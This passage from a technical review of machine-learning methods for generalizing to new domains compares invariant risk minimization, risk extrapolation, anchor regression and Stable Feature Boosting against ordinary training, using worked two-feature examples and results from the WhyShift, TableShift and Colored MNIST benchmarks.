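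Kamath and colleagues point out that the example works only if the training domains barely overlap, so that the representation can memorize them. They cite Ahuja and colleagues, who argue that IRM can beat ERM only when the domains' supports overlap substantially. A less flexible model also limits the problem. Grunenwald and colleagues' linear classifier could not switch rules in this way on its fixed inputs, but they caution that IRM may behave differently when all of a large network's parameters are trainable.

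### When a stable feature has unequal losses

Risk extrapolation can reject a stable feature because the feature's distribution changes. In the earlier rash example, predictions from the rash have a higher error rate at a hospital where 60% of patients have a rash than at one where 10% do, so a penalty on unequal losses discourages using the rash. The penalty could then favor an unstable feature with similar error rates at both hospitals.

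Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, correct for this by weighting each example's loss before comparing domains. The weight is the density of the example's stable features in the other domain. For the two hospitals, the weighted losses are

0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.0336

0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0336

In each product, the first number is the share of the hospital's own patients with that rash status, the second is the other hospital's share, and the third is the error rate, which is 50% for patients with a rash and 1% for the rest. Swapping the hospitals only swaps the first two numbers, so the weighted losses are equal for any predictor that uses only the stable feature. This corrects the unfair comparison, but the method still needs many domains. Wong and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, a predictor with equal weighted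 losses cannot use the unstable features if there are more domains than unstable features and the domains are not in some special arrangement.

They tested it on a version of Colored MNIST in which some digits have noisier labels than others. They calculated the penalties for a simplified version in which the only inputs were the digit and the color, and the mix of digits also differed between domains. The V-REx penalty was 0.0011 for a predictor that used the digit and 0.0004 for one that used the color, so V-REx favored the unstable feature. The weighted penalty was 0 for the digit predictor and 0.0008 for the color predictor. The results on images were consistent with these calculations.

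| Method | Test accuracy, same mix of digits | Test accuracy, different mix of digits |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| IRM | 67.2% | 61.3% |
| V-REx | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Weighted risk invariance | 75.1% | 74.7% |

With unlimited data, a change in the mix of digits does not mislead IRM, because IRM compares the mean label at each value of Φ. Wong and colleagues argue that such a change does increase the amount of data IRM needs, since IRM averages the slope over a whole domain and a violation in a small part of the data has little effect. The fall in IRM's accuracy in the table is weak evidence for this claim, because it is about as large as its sampling error. The fall for V-REx is nearly three times its sampling error.

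The remedy also requires the density of the stable features, which nobody knows before finding those features. Wong and colleagues alternate between training the predictor and estimating the densities, without a guarantee that this converges. They chose settings using labeled data from the test domain. On five collections of real images, the method averaged 62.5% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for ERM and 61.0% for V-REx, so the large gain appeared only on data with the specific problem the method addresses.

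Ignoring differences in loss between domains can also lead to a poor choice of feature. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two features, each of which has a stable relationship with the label on its own, though the two together do not. A predictor based on the first feature has a loss of 0.47 in every domain, while a predictor based on the second has a loss that ranges from about 0.455 to 0.5. If the second predictor's losses in the training domains are near the low end of that range, IRM chooses the second feature, even though in the worst domain it does no better than always predicting zero. A penalty on unequal losses would favor the first of these two predictors.

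### Domains that differ too little

Comparing the training domains cannot remove an unstable feature whose relationship with the label is the same in all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that this happens when the training domains do not vary the right factors. Removing such a feature requires another assumption or more varied data.

*Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) is based on another assumption, that stable features vary less within each class than features that only appear stable. It adds a penalty on this variation, measured by entropy, to the IRM objective. On a ten-digit version of Colored MNIST, test accuracy rose from 61.5% with IRM to 85.7% with the penalty. On the original two-class version, accuracy with the penalty was 17.5%, about the same as ERM's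 17.2%.

The assumption is false in the two-class version, which may explain the difference. In the pooled training data for the corresponding two-bit example, the entropy given the label is 0.81 bits for shape and 0.61 bits for color, so the penalty favors color.

More varied data are a safer solution where a developer can get them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, calculate how much variation matters in a linear model with normally distributed data. If k of the d features are stable and there are m training domains, the number of examples needed per domain is proportional to

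k(d − k) / (mγ²)

where γ measures how much the unstable features' averages, given the stable features, differ between domains. Halving the number of domains doubles the examples needed from each, but halving γ quadruples them. If the unstable features relate to the label in the same way in every domain, no amount of data is enough.

A few very different domains can therefore be more useful than many similar ones, but the formula assumes that every unstable direction varies across the domains, which requires more domains than unstable features. Zhou and colleagues argue, under an unproven assumption, that finding the stable features can be computationally hard even when the data are sufficient to identify them.

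ERM also sometimes improves when the domains are more varied. In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) trained classifiers on two pairs of Colored MNIST domains and tested them on data where color agrees with the label 10% of the time.

| Color agreement in training | ERM, test accuracy | IRM, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 28.3% | 15.2% |
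| 90% and 50% | 49.5% | 57.4% |

A classifier trained on gray images reached 64.5%. The larger shift brought ERM closer to the stable predictor, but ERM still relied on color. IRM's 15.2% is far below the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported with the same color frequencies, which shows that its results can depend heavily on the training setup.

Zheng and Teng support their argument with two kinds of theorem. The first shows that ERM's solution is a stable predictor if the label has a linear causal relationship with the inputs and neither the domain nor any hidden variable affects that relationship. The second bounds the share of domains in which a learned predictor is far from the correct one. This bound improves as the domains differ more, up to a limit set by the number of domains. It requires more than three domains, so it does not cover the experiment with two. Zheng and Teng used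 only synthetic data, and they acknowledge that few real datasets meet the causal assumption.

The experiment also has a simpler explanation. ERM pools its training data, so differences between domains can affect it only by changing the pooled data. Lowering the second domain's color agreement from 80% to 50% lowers the pooled agreement from 85% to 70%, which is below shape's 75%, so the best classifier for the pooled data follows shape. The same would be true of two identical domains with 70% color agreement, even though there is no shift between them. Zhou and colleagues' tests on photographs of birds and celebrities have the same limitation, because their more "diverse" training sets also had a weaker overall link between the unstable feature and the label.

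Grunenwald and colleagues separated the two effects for IRMv1 in two of their three kinds of shortcut by keeping the average agreement between shortcut and label at 85% and changing only the gap between the training domains. With no gap, IRMv1 could not detect the shortcut and gave the same result as ERM. With even a small gap, it often began to discard the shortcut, and accuracy on the reversed test data tended to rise as the gap widened.

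## Do classifiers built on stable features do better in new domains?

Even if a method avoids these failures and finds the best stable feature, a classifier built on that feature can be less accurate than ERM in most new domains. Its theoretical guarantee covers only the worst domain.

### Optimal against the worst domain

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove this guarantee for squared error. Let X_S be a stable set of variables, and let the predictor be the mean label given those variables:

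f*(x) = E[Y | X_S = x_S]

Now consider all the domains in which P(Y|X_S) is the same as in training, whatever happens to the other variables. The theorem states that f* minimizes

sup_P E_P[ (Y − f(X))² ]

over all continuous functions f of the full input, where the supremum is the worst loss in any of these domains.

To see why, take any domain in the family and replace the variables outside X_S with noise that is independent of the label and X_S. The new domain is still in the family, because P(Y|X_S) has not changed. No predictor can beat f* there, because the noise is useless for predicting the label. Since f* ignores the replaced variables, its loss is the same in both domains. Any other predictor's loss in the new domain is therefore at least as high as f*'s loss in the original. This holds for every domain in the family, so no predictor can have a lower worst-case loss than f*.

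The argument assumes that P(Y|X_S) stays the same in the new domain and that the family includes every domain that meets this condition, even those where the other variables become pure noise. If the developer can rule out such domains, a predictor that uses more variables may do better in the worst case. The theorem also doesn't determine which stable set to use. In the two-bit example, a constant is stable too, so always predicting zero is also optimal, but against a larger family that includes domains where the relationship between shape and the label reverses.

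In the two-bit example, a classifier that follows shape is 75% accurate in every domain, while one that follows color is 90% accurate in the first training domain but 10% accurate in the test domain. Using shape protects against that drop, but it lowers accuracy wherever color agrees with the label more than 75% of the time. Suppose color agrees with the label 85% of the time in most new domains, as it does in the pooled training data, but only 10% of the time in a fraction p of them. The color classifier's average accuracy is then (85 − 75p)%, which is above 75% as long as p is less than about 0.13. A developer who cares about average accuracy should therefore use color unless reversals are more common than that, while one who can't accept failure in any domain should use shape.

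### Choosing a point between the two

Some methods let the developer choose how much protection to buy. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, describe anchor regression as a balance between linear models that use every variable and those that use only causes. When the "anchor" is the domain, the method minimizes

E[ (r − r̄_E)² ] + γ E[ r̄_E² ]

where r = Y − βᵀX is the prediction error and r̄_E is its average in domain E. At γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that are systematically too high or too low in some domain.

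For example, suppose a train's delay equals the severity of the ice plus noise, and the crowd on the platform equals the delay plus the station's usual crowd plus more noise, with both noise terms having variance 1. The usual crowd is one unit above average at one training station and one unit below at the other. Anchor regression gives the crowd a weight of 1/(2 + γ) and the ice the remaining weight. The table shows the squared error at new stations whose usual crowd is one, two or five units from the average.

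| γ | Weight on the crowd | Error at 1 unit | Error at 2 units | Error at 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary least squares) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.42 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| No limit (ice only) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Here the predictor fit with a given γ minimizes the worst error over stations up to √γ units from the average. The predictor that uses only ice, the stable feature, never has the lowest error in the table. Ordinary least squares has lower error than the ice-only predictor at any station less than two units from the average, a distance twice the variation seen in training.

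Anchor regression protects only against changes in averages. It would not help in the two-bit example, because the label, shape and color all have an average of zero in every domain. The second term is therefore zero for every predictor, so γ has no effect.

Quantile risk minimization, which Eastwood and colleagues proposed in 2022, looks for the predictor with the lowest risk at a chosen quantile α of the risks across domains. Suppose color agrees with the label 85% of the time in nine out of ten domains and 10% of the time in the tenth. At α = 0.8, the color classifier's error rate is 15%, lower than the shape classifier's 25%. At α = 0.95, the color classifier's error rate is 90%, so the method would choose shape. But estimating a high quantile takes many domains. If there are only three or four and the correlation between color and label doesn't reverse in any of them, the observed risks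 contain no example of the failure.

### How often P(Y|X) changes in real data

Discarding unstable features makes sense only if some features are unstable. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how much of the accuracy lost in new domains comes from changes in P(Y|X). They used five tabular datasets about income, moving house, public health insurance, traffic accidents and taxi rides, and built a benchmark from them called WhyShift.

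To separate the two kinds of shift, they compare the domains on inputs that both contain. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of the inputs in the training and test domains, the shared distribution is proportional to

p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is close to zero wherever either domain has few examples. A classifier's accuracy on these shared inputs can differ depending on whether the labels come from the training domain or the test domain. This difference is the part of the drop due to Y|X shift. The rest comes from the change in which inputs are common.

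In 87.2% of the 169 domain pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points, Y|X shift accounted for over half of the drop (the paper's introduction gives 80%). The pairs are not independent, since the same states and cities recur, and the threshold excludes pairs where accuracy hardly changed. The next table shows eight examples. Its last column shows how well a straight line predicts test accuracy from training-domain accuracy across thousands of models.

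| Task and domains | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to Y\|X shift | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
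| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

In the last row, Liu and colleagues created the shift artificially by changing the age mix within California. They also looked at five datasets that researchers often use to compare demographic groups. A classifier trained on the largest group did not do much worse on the smallest group than one trained on the smallest group, so P(Y|X) seems similar in both. Y|X shift is therefore common between places in these data, but much less common between demographic groups.

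Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the cause. A table with nine facts about a person leaves out much of what determines their income, and the missing facts can vary between places. A photograph, however, usually contains most of what someone needs to label it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) likewise attributes the rarity of Y|X shift in vision to people labeling different images consistently. Results on tables may therefore not apply to images.

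*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) introduced TableShift, a benchmark of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. Gardner and colleagues included a task only if well-tuned standard models were significantly less accurate in the new domain. The drop in accuracy ranges from 1.25 points, for predicting income in another region, to 34.5 points, for predicting whether students at other schools will answer a question correctly. The size of the drop was strongly related to how much the label frequencies changed. We can't tell from this how often P(Y|X) changes, because label frequencies can change under any kind of shift.

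TableShift tested 19 methods, including IRM, risk extrapolation and domain-adversarial training. None consistently beat the baselines, which were a simple neural network and three methods based on decision trees. Some methods designed for robustness lost less accuracy in new domains, but only because they were less accurate in the training domains.

*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested TabPFN v2, a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables generated from structural causal models. On nine datasets from WhyShift and TableShift, XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both concept shift and covariate shift, though its lead was smaller under covariate shift. The study didn't include IRM or similar methods, so it doesn't test whether using stable features helps, but it suggests that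 pretraining on data from causal models isn't enough to make a predictor robust to changes in P(Y|X).

### A change in P(Y|X) does not imply a stable subset

WhyShift measures Y|X shift for all the recorded variables together, so the share of a performance drop due to Y|X shift doesn't show whether removing some variables would eliminate the shift. Both the two-bit example and the earlier drug example would show Y|X shift. In the two-bit example, removing color would eliminate it. In the drug example, the hospitals don't record severity and no subset of the recorded variables is stable, so removing some of them would only lose information.

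In one of their examples, Liu and colleagues reduced the shift by adding a variable instead of removing one. They trained income classifiers for California and Puerto Rico. The people on whom the two classifiers disagreed most were mainly college-educated and worked in fields such as management, business and education. Since such jobs depend on communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, the researchers added each person's English proficiency from the census data. This reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1.

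We would expect this if English proficiency were a missing cause of income. English proficiency and the original nine variables seem to form a nearly stable set across California and Puerto Rico. Adding it made no significant difference for South Dakota, so the same set isn't stable everywhere. Each new domain may differ in some other unrecorded way.

### Causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the causal argument most directly, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They compared models trained on causes of the label with models trained on every available feature, using 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen of the tasks came from TableShift and two from other sources.

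Nobody knows the true causal graph for these tasks, so Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and advice from a doctor. They called a feature "causal" only if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects the feature. The larger "arguably causal" group also includes features that plausibly affect the label, and features that probably affect it but may also be affected by it. "Anti-causal" features are almost certainly effects of the label.

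For predicting diabetes, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal, since diabetes raises the risk of both. For predicting deaths in hospital, five of the 7,491 features were causal and 1,445 were arguably causal.

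They then trained about 42,000 models, including decision-tree methods, neural networks and methods designed for new domains. They chose settings using data from the training domains only. The main results were:

- In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the training and the new domains, up to the margin of error.
- Arguably causal features did at least as well as causal features in all 16 tasks, again up to the margin of error.
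- Models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common label in seven tasks.
- The drop in accuracy was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in seven tasks. The reverse happened only for deaths in hospital, where the causal models predicted the most common label.

Five tasks had anti-causal features, which are effects of the label. Models that used only these features did no better than a constant prediction in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. A feature that is unreliable alone can therefore still help a model that has other information.

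Algorithms designed to find stable features did not do better than the researchers' own selections. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods never beat standard models trained on arguably causal features. ICP found causes in only one of six tasks, but the fact that it found none in the other five doesn't show that no stable set of features exists.

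Nastl and Hardt also checked whether putting features in the wrong groups could explain their findings. They removed features from the causal group one at a time, added features to the arguably causal group, and tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. Only a few random subsets, all in the task about students' answers, did significantly better in the new domain than the full set of features. All of these omitted the skill that the question tested. This is odd, because the skill clearly affects whether a student answers correctly. One possible explanation is that schools differ in which skills they teach well, so the link between skill and success changes from school to school.

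These checks make it unlikely that a few errors in sorting the features produced the result, but they don't rule out a better stable subset. The food stamps task has 28 features and about 268 million possible subsets, so 500 is a tiny sample. The study also sorted features by causal role and didn't test whether P(Y|feature) stayed the same across domains. The result is strong evidence against using causal knowledge to choose features in data like these, but weaker evidence against choosing stable features.

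### Mild shifts

Nastl and Hardt do not think their findings contradict the theory. The worst-case theorem allows arbitrarily large changes in the features, and real domains may differ much less. Their simulations supported earlier findings that causal features give the best accuracy only when the shift is strong. The anchor regression example shows the same pattern, since a predictor that used the crowd, an unstable feature, did better until the new station was quite unlike the training stations.

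Some experiments by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues fit this explanation. On data about students in different schools, their method of selecting a stable subset of features did no better or worse than ordinary regression on the pooled data. They suggest the schools were too similar for the selection to matter.

The method was also tested on yeast, where the differences are extreme because experimenters delete genes. The data record the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and 1,479 samples that each lack one known gene. The task was to predict one gene's activity from ten others. Each test held out the single sample in which one of the ten predictors had been deleted. If the deleted gene was a cause of the target, it should still be a good predictor, but if it was merely correlated with the target, relying on it could produce a large error.

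In 39 problems where the deleted gene was a cause, pooled regression did well, as expected. In 269 problems where it was not, pooled regression made more severe mistakes than the stable subset did. Always predicting the average worked comparatively well in the 269 problems but poorly in the 39. The stable subset gave reasonable predictions in both groups, and choosing it did not require knowing which genes were causes. This is one of the few tests on real data where selecting stable variables helped, and it used deliberate interventions on the predictors.

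A shift that is "mild" in this sense can still change P(Y|X). Nastl and Hardt observe that under covariate shift, where domains differ only in how common each kind of case is, the best classifier for one domain can be the best for all of them. Liu and colleagues found that P(Y|X) often changes, but the most accurate guess changes only if a different label becomes the most likely. If people with the same feature value have an 80% chance of earning above the threshold in one state and a 60% chance in another, the best guess is the same in both states, even though the feature is unstable.

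The shifts in the two studies also differ in size. The drop is 1.25 points on TableShift's income task and about 10 points in WhyShift for California to Puerto Rico. Nastl and Hardt's results are therefore compatible with large Y|X shifts between some places, but they don't show which features would be best there.

### Missing causes and hidden confounders

The theory also requires the data to include all the direct causes of the label. When some are missing, other variables can help as proxies. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their strict selection risks leaving out relevant causes, and that hidden factors may affect both the features and the label. They also note that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be the same everywhere. For instance, smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but much less in California.

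Reddy and colleagues extend this to explain why using all features works. They consider a hidden variable U that affects both the inputs and the label, and whose distribution differs between domains. In one of their simulations, the label rises with X within every domain but falls with X in a regression on the pooled data, because domains with higher X have a different average U. IRM, risk extrapolation and group DRO produced similar errors. Including in the regression summary statistics of X for each domain, such as its mean and quantiles, restored the correct direction. Adding a variable that reflects U improved the predictions further.

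Such a variable helps in the drug example, where 58% of treated patients recover at one hospital and 70% at the other. Suppose both hospitals also record a scan that is abnormal for 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. The scan has no effect on recovery. But among treated patients with an abnormal scan, 51% recover at the first hospital and 54% at the second, a gap of 3 points instead of 12. Among treated patients with a normal scan, the gap is 8 points. Selecting only causes of recovery would exclude the scan and make the predictor less stable.

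Reddy and colleagues' more general theorem is less convincing. Let Ŷ be the prediction, and let I(A;B|C) be the information that A gives about B once C is known. They state that, with a hidden confounder,

I(Y;Ŷ) = I(Φ;Y|E) − I(Φ;Y|Ŷ)

and conclude that a model should learn relationships specific to each domain. However, the standard rules of information theory give an extra term on the right, I(Y;E) − I(Y;E|Φ), which need not be zero. Suppose a feature and the label are both common in one domain and rare in another but almost unrelated within each. The feature then helps predict the label in the pooled data, even though I(Φ;Y|E) is close to zero. The equation therefore can't hold in general.

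The paper's evidence that hidden confounding is common in real data has problems too. The paper estimates I(Y;E|X) at between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of eight TableShift datasets, but the labels are binary, so the true value can't exceed 1 bit. It also infers confounding from several kinds of shift occurring together, but a change in the label's own equation or in how the label's effects arise could produce a similar pattern.

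Their experiments do provide a useful second look at the choice of features. The table gives average accuracy in the new domains.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network with ERM | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

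The small group of causal features always did worst, as Nastl and Hardt found. But the difference between using arguably causal features and using all features is small, and neither is consistently better. Most of the gain thus comes from including plausible causes that the strict definition left out, as we would expect if missing causes were the main problem. The low scores for IRM and V-REx are harder to interpret because they are averages over five random choices of settings, to which both methods are sensitive.

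### Do the benchmarks test the right thing?

Similar results appeared earlier for images. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a collection of image datasets and methods for comparing domain generalization under the same conditions. According to Nastl and Hardt, its main finding was that no method, including IRM and risk extrapolation, systematically outperformed ERM. The more recent results for weighted risk invariance on real images are consistent with this finding.

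Classifiers trained on all features also did best on Nastl and Hardt's medical tasks, such as predicting hospital readmission, sepsis and deaths in intensive care. Reddy and colleagues also point to a real medical dataset on which ERM was competitive with Eastwood and colleagues' method, which was designed to use both stable and unstable features.

A common objection is that these benchmarks contain no correlation that reverses, so a classifier can't score higher by avoiding one. Salaudeen and colleagues made this argument about popular benchmarks in 2025. The two-bit example shows what a suitable benchmark would look like. A classifier that follows color on a random fraction q of inputs and shape on the rest has an accuracy of 75 + 10q percent on the pooled training data and 75 − 65q percent in the test domain. Test accuracy therefore falls by 6.5 points for each point gained in training,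 and the classifiers that are most accurate in training are the least accurate in the new domain.

TableShift shows the opposite pattern. Across its tasks and models, accuracy in the training domains and accuracy in the new domain have a correlation of 0.81. Part of this correlation arises because some tasks are easier than others in every domain, so it doesn't rule out a reversal within a single task. In WhyShift, Liu and colleagues compared models on one pair of domains at a time and often found a weak relationship, particularly when Y|X shift was large. A weak relationship makes it hard to predict which model will do best, but it isn't the clear reversal that favors stable features.

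The objection explains why ERM does so well on these benchmarks, but it doesn't show that stable features would do better in practice. Researchers can always build a dataset in which a correlation reverses, as with Colored MNIST, and methods such as IRM often do best on it. Neither kind of benchmark measures how often such reversals happen in use, which is what matters to a developer. If anything, TableShift's task selection should have favored robust methods, because it kept only tasks where standard models lost accuracy.

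Rankings also depend on how researchers choose each method's settings. Liu and colleagues compared 22 algorithms for tabular data, none designed to find stable features, and found that the ranking changed from one pair of domains to another. When methods were trained on data from California and tested on data from Puerto Rico, choosing settings with labeled Puerto Rican data substantially improved both tree-based methods and methods that minimize a worst-case loss. Three ways of choosing settings with only Californian data performed similarly, without that improvement. Tuning methods on the test domain can therefore make them look better than they would be for a developer with no data from that domain.

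Nastl and Hardt argue that supporters of causal methods now need to provide real datasets where these methods succeed, and they name a few candidates. One is predicting which pneumonia patients will die if they are treated outside a hospital. In hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower death rate than others because doctors treated them more intensively. A model that learned to associate asthma with lower risk could be dangerously wrong about patients who stay at home. Another candidate is predicting deaths after a hospital replaces its record-keeping software, which can change how staff record a patient's condition without changing the disease. For images, they cite promising results on camera-trap photographs and on a version of PACS with a spurious correlation.

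## Can unstable features be used safely in a new domain?

A classifier that ignores all unstable features can't be misled by them, but it loses the information they carry. In the two-bit test domain, where color usually disagrees with the label, a classifier that read color in reverse would be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for one that uses only shape. The loss can grow as developers add training domains. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that adding a domain can only shrink the set of features that are stable across all domains, so a method may discard a feature that is reliable in most domains but not in every one.

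To use color, a developer has to find out how it relates to the label in the new domain. A few labeled examples would show this directly, and under some conditions unlabeled examples are enough.

### Adapting with a few labels

In the two-bit test domain, five labeled examples would be enough to show that color has reversed, since color would disagree with the label in most of them 99% of the time. Retraining a whole neural network takes far more data, so methods for this setting keep most of the network fixed. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, propose a predictor for domain e of the form

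fᵉ(X) = g(X) + Mᵉ h(X)

Here g is a stable predictor shared by all domains, h is a representation of the unstable features, and Mᵉ is a linear map. In a new domain, the developer adjusts only a linear layer, which takes few examples. The method, called ACTIR, makes the same assumptions as Wang and Veitch's anti-causal case, in which the label causes the input, so g and h should be independent given the label. Training only enforces the weaker condition that g and h are uncorrelated within each class, so it may not completely separate stable and unstable features.

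Last-layer retraining is simpler. The developer trains a network with ERM, freezes everything except the last layer, and refits that layer on held-out data. This works if the network has learned both shape and color but its last layer gives color too much weight.

The held-out data determines what the new layer learns. With labeled data from the two-bit test domain, it could learn the reversed relationship between color and label and reach 90% accuracy. The original method, deep feature reweighting, instead uses a set in which every combination of label and unstable feature is equally common. Color then agrees with the label half the time, so the new layer learns not to rely on it and reaches 75%. This version also requires someone to identify the unstable feature and annotate it in the held-out examples.

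*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested last-layer retraining on two image datasets and two text datasets. Retraining did not improve on ERM when the held-out data had the same balance of groups as the training data, although earlier studies had found that it helped even then. It raised worst-group accuracy considerably when the held-out data were better balanced, so the benefit comes mainly from the data. Retraining one layer still takes much less compute than retraining the whole network.

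*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that earlier layers are often far more useful in new domains than the last layer. Classifiers built on earlier layers without any data from the new domain often did about as well as a last layer retrained on such data. The paper suggests that this is due to neural collapse, in which the final features of each class shrink toward a single point during training and lose other information. Hill and colleagues found little sign of neural collapse on their four datasets after the usual amount of training, so the explanation may not apply generally.

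### Stable Feature Boosting

Labels from a new domain can be expensive, or may arrive only after the classifier has made its decisions. Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), which Eastwood and colleagues introduced in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, needs only unlabeled inputs from the new domain. It uses the stable feature X_S to estimate how the unstable feature X_U relates to the label there, under three assumptions:

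- X_S is stable, so P(Y|X_S) is the same in the new domain as in training.
- X_S is informative, so it helps predict the label in the new domain.
- X_S and X_U are independent given the label, within each domain.

The two-bit example meets all three. The railway example does too if the only change is in how crowds form, because ice and crowds are independent once we know whether the train is late.

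SFB first gives each unlabeled input a pseudo-label Ŷ, a guess at the true label. In the theorem behind the method, this guess is drawn at random from P(Y|X_S). In the two-bit test domain, an input with shape 1 gets a positive pseudo-label with probability 0.75, and an input with shape −1 gets one with probability 0.25. The pseudo-labels are right 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time in each class. The developer can calculate this accuracy without true labels, because the stable predictor's probabilities determine it.

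The next step is to see how the pseudo-labels vary with color. Among test inputs with color 1, 40% get a positive pseudo-label. This overstates the chance that Y=1, because mistakes in the pseudo-labels pull the figure toward 50%. But the mistakes depend only on shape, which is independent of color given the label, so they are equally common for both colors. If ε₁ and ε₀ are the pseudo-labels' accuracies on positive and negative examples, then

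P(Ŷ=1|X_U) = ε₁ P(Y=1|X_U) + (1 − ε₀)(1 − P(Y=1|X_U))

and solving for the unknown probability gives

P(Y=1|X_U) = ( P(Ŷ=1|X_U) + ε₀ − 1 ) / ( ε₀ + ε₁ − 1 )

For color 1, this is (0.40 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.10, which is the true value. Lipton and colleagues use the same arithmetic to estimate disease prevalence, but SFB applies it separately at each value of the unstable feature.

SFB then combines the two predictions. With logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of p, the rule is

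logit P(Y=1|X_S,X_U) = logit P(Y=1|X_S) + logit P(Y=1|X_U) − logit P(Y=1)

The last term prevents double-counting the class frequencies, which both predictions already reflect. When shape and color are both 1, the rule gives the correct probability of 0.25 that Y=1. With the uncorrected figure of 0.40, it would give 0.67. The classifier would keep following shape whenever shape and color conflict, and its accuracy would stay at 75% instead of rising to 90%.

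Eastwood and colleagues prove that, as the amount of unlabeled data grows, SFB approaches the best possible classifier that uses both features, if its model of the pseudo-labels is accurate. The stable feature can predict the label only slightly better than chance, but the weaker it is, the more data SFB needs. To reduce noise, SFB uses the stable predictor's probabilities directly instead of drawing random labels from them. With this method, about nine unlabeled examples in the two-bit test domain give as precise an estimate for color as one labeled example. If shape agreed with the label only 55% of the time, it would take about 280.

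For images, SFB must also learn the two features from the training domains. It minimizes

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(stable predictor) + Rᵉ(combined predictor) ] + λ_S · (stability penalty) + λ_C · (dependence penalty)

where the weights λ_S and λ_C control how strongly it enforces stability and independence given the label. The experiments used IRM's penalty for stability and ACTIR's for independence. The stable predictor must also be calibrated, since both the correction and the combination rule treat its outputs as probabilities.

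In the new domain, SFB trains the unstable predictor alone on the stable predictor's pseudo-labels. The combined predictor would learn nothing from them, because the stable predictor already predicts these labels and the easiest solution is to give the unstable feature no weight.

### How much SFB improves accuracy

Eastwood and colleagues compared SFB with ERM and IRM on five datasets. The first synthetic dataset has the same feature structure as the two-bit example. In the second, described earlier, the unstable feature is a noisy record of whether the label differs from the stable feature. The PACS figures are averages over its four domains.

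| Dataset | ERM | IRM | SFB before adaptation | SFB after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First synthetic dataset | 9.9% | 74.9% | 74.7% | 89.2% |
| Second synthetic dataset | 11.6% | 69.6% | 74.9% | 88.6% |
| Colored MNIST | 27.9% | 69.7% | 70.6% | 88.1% |
| PACS | 78.0% | 78.3% | 78.8% | 81.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 89.8% | 90.3% |

On Colored MNIST, SFB nearly matched the 89.9% accuracy of a network trained on labeled data from the test domain. Adapting with uncorrected pseudo-labels raised accuracy from 70.6% to 78.0%, and adding the correction raised it to 83.4%. Calibrating the stable predictor as well raised it to 84.9%. Accuracy reached 88.7% after five rounds in total, with new pseudo-labels made from the improved predictions each time, although the theorem does not cover repeated rounds.

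They also varied how often color agrees with the label in the test domain and compared SFB with ordinary pseudo-labeling, in which a network retrains all its layers on its own predictions.

| Method | Color agrees 90% of the time | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with ordinary pseudo-labels | 90.0% | 50.1% | 9.9% |
| IRM without adaptation | 70.3% | 69.9% | 69.6% |
| IRM with ordinary pseudo-labels | 89.4% | 63.5% | 87.2% |
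| SFB | 90.5% | 69.2% | 88.7% |

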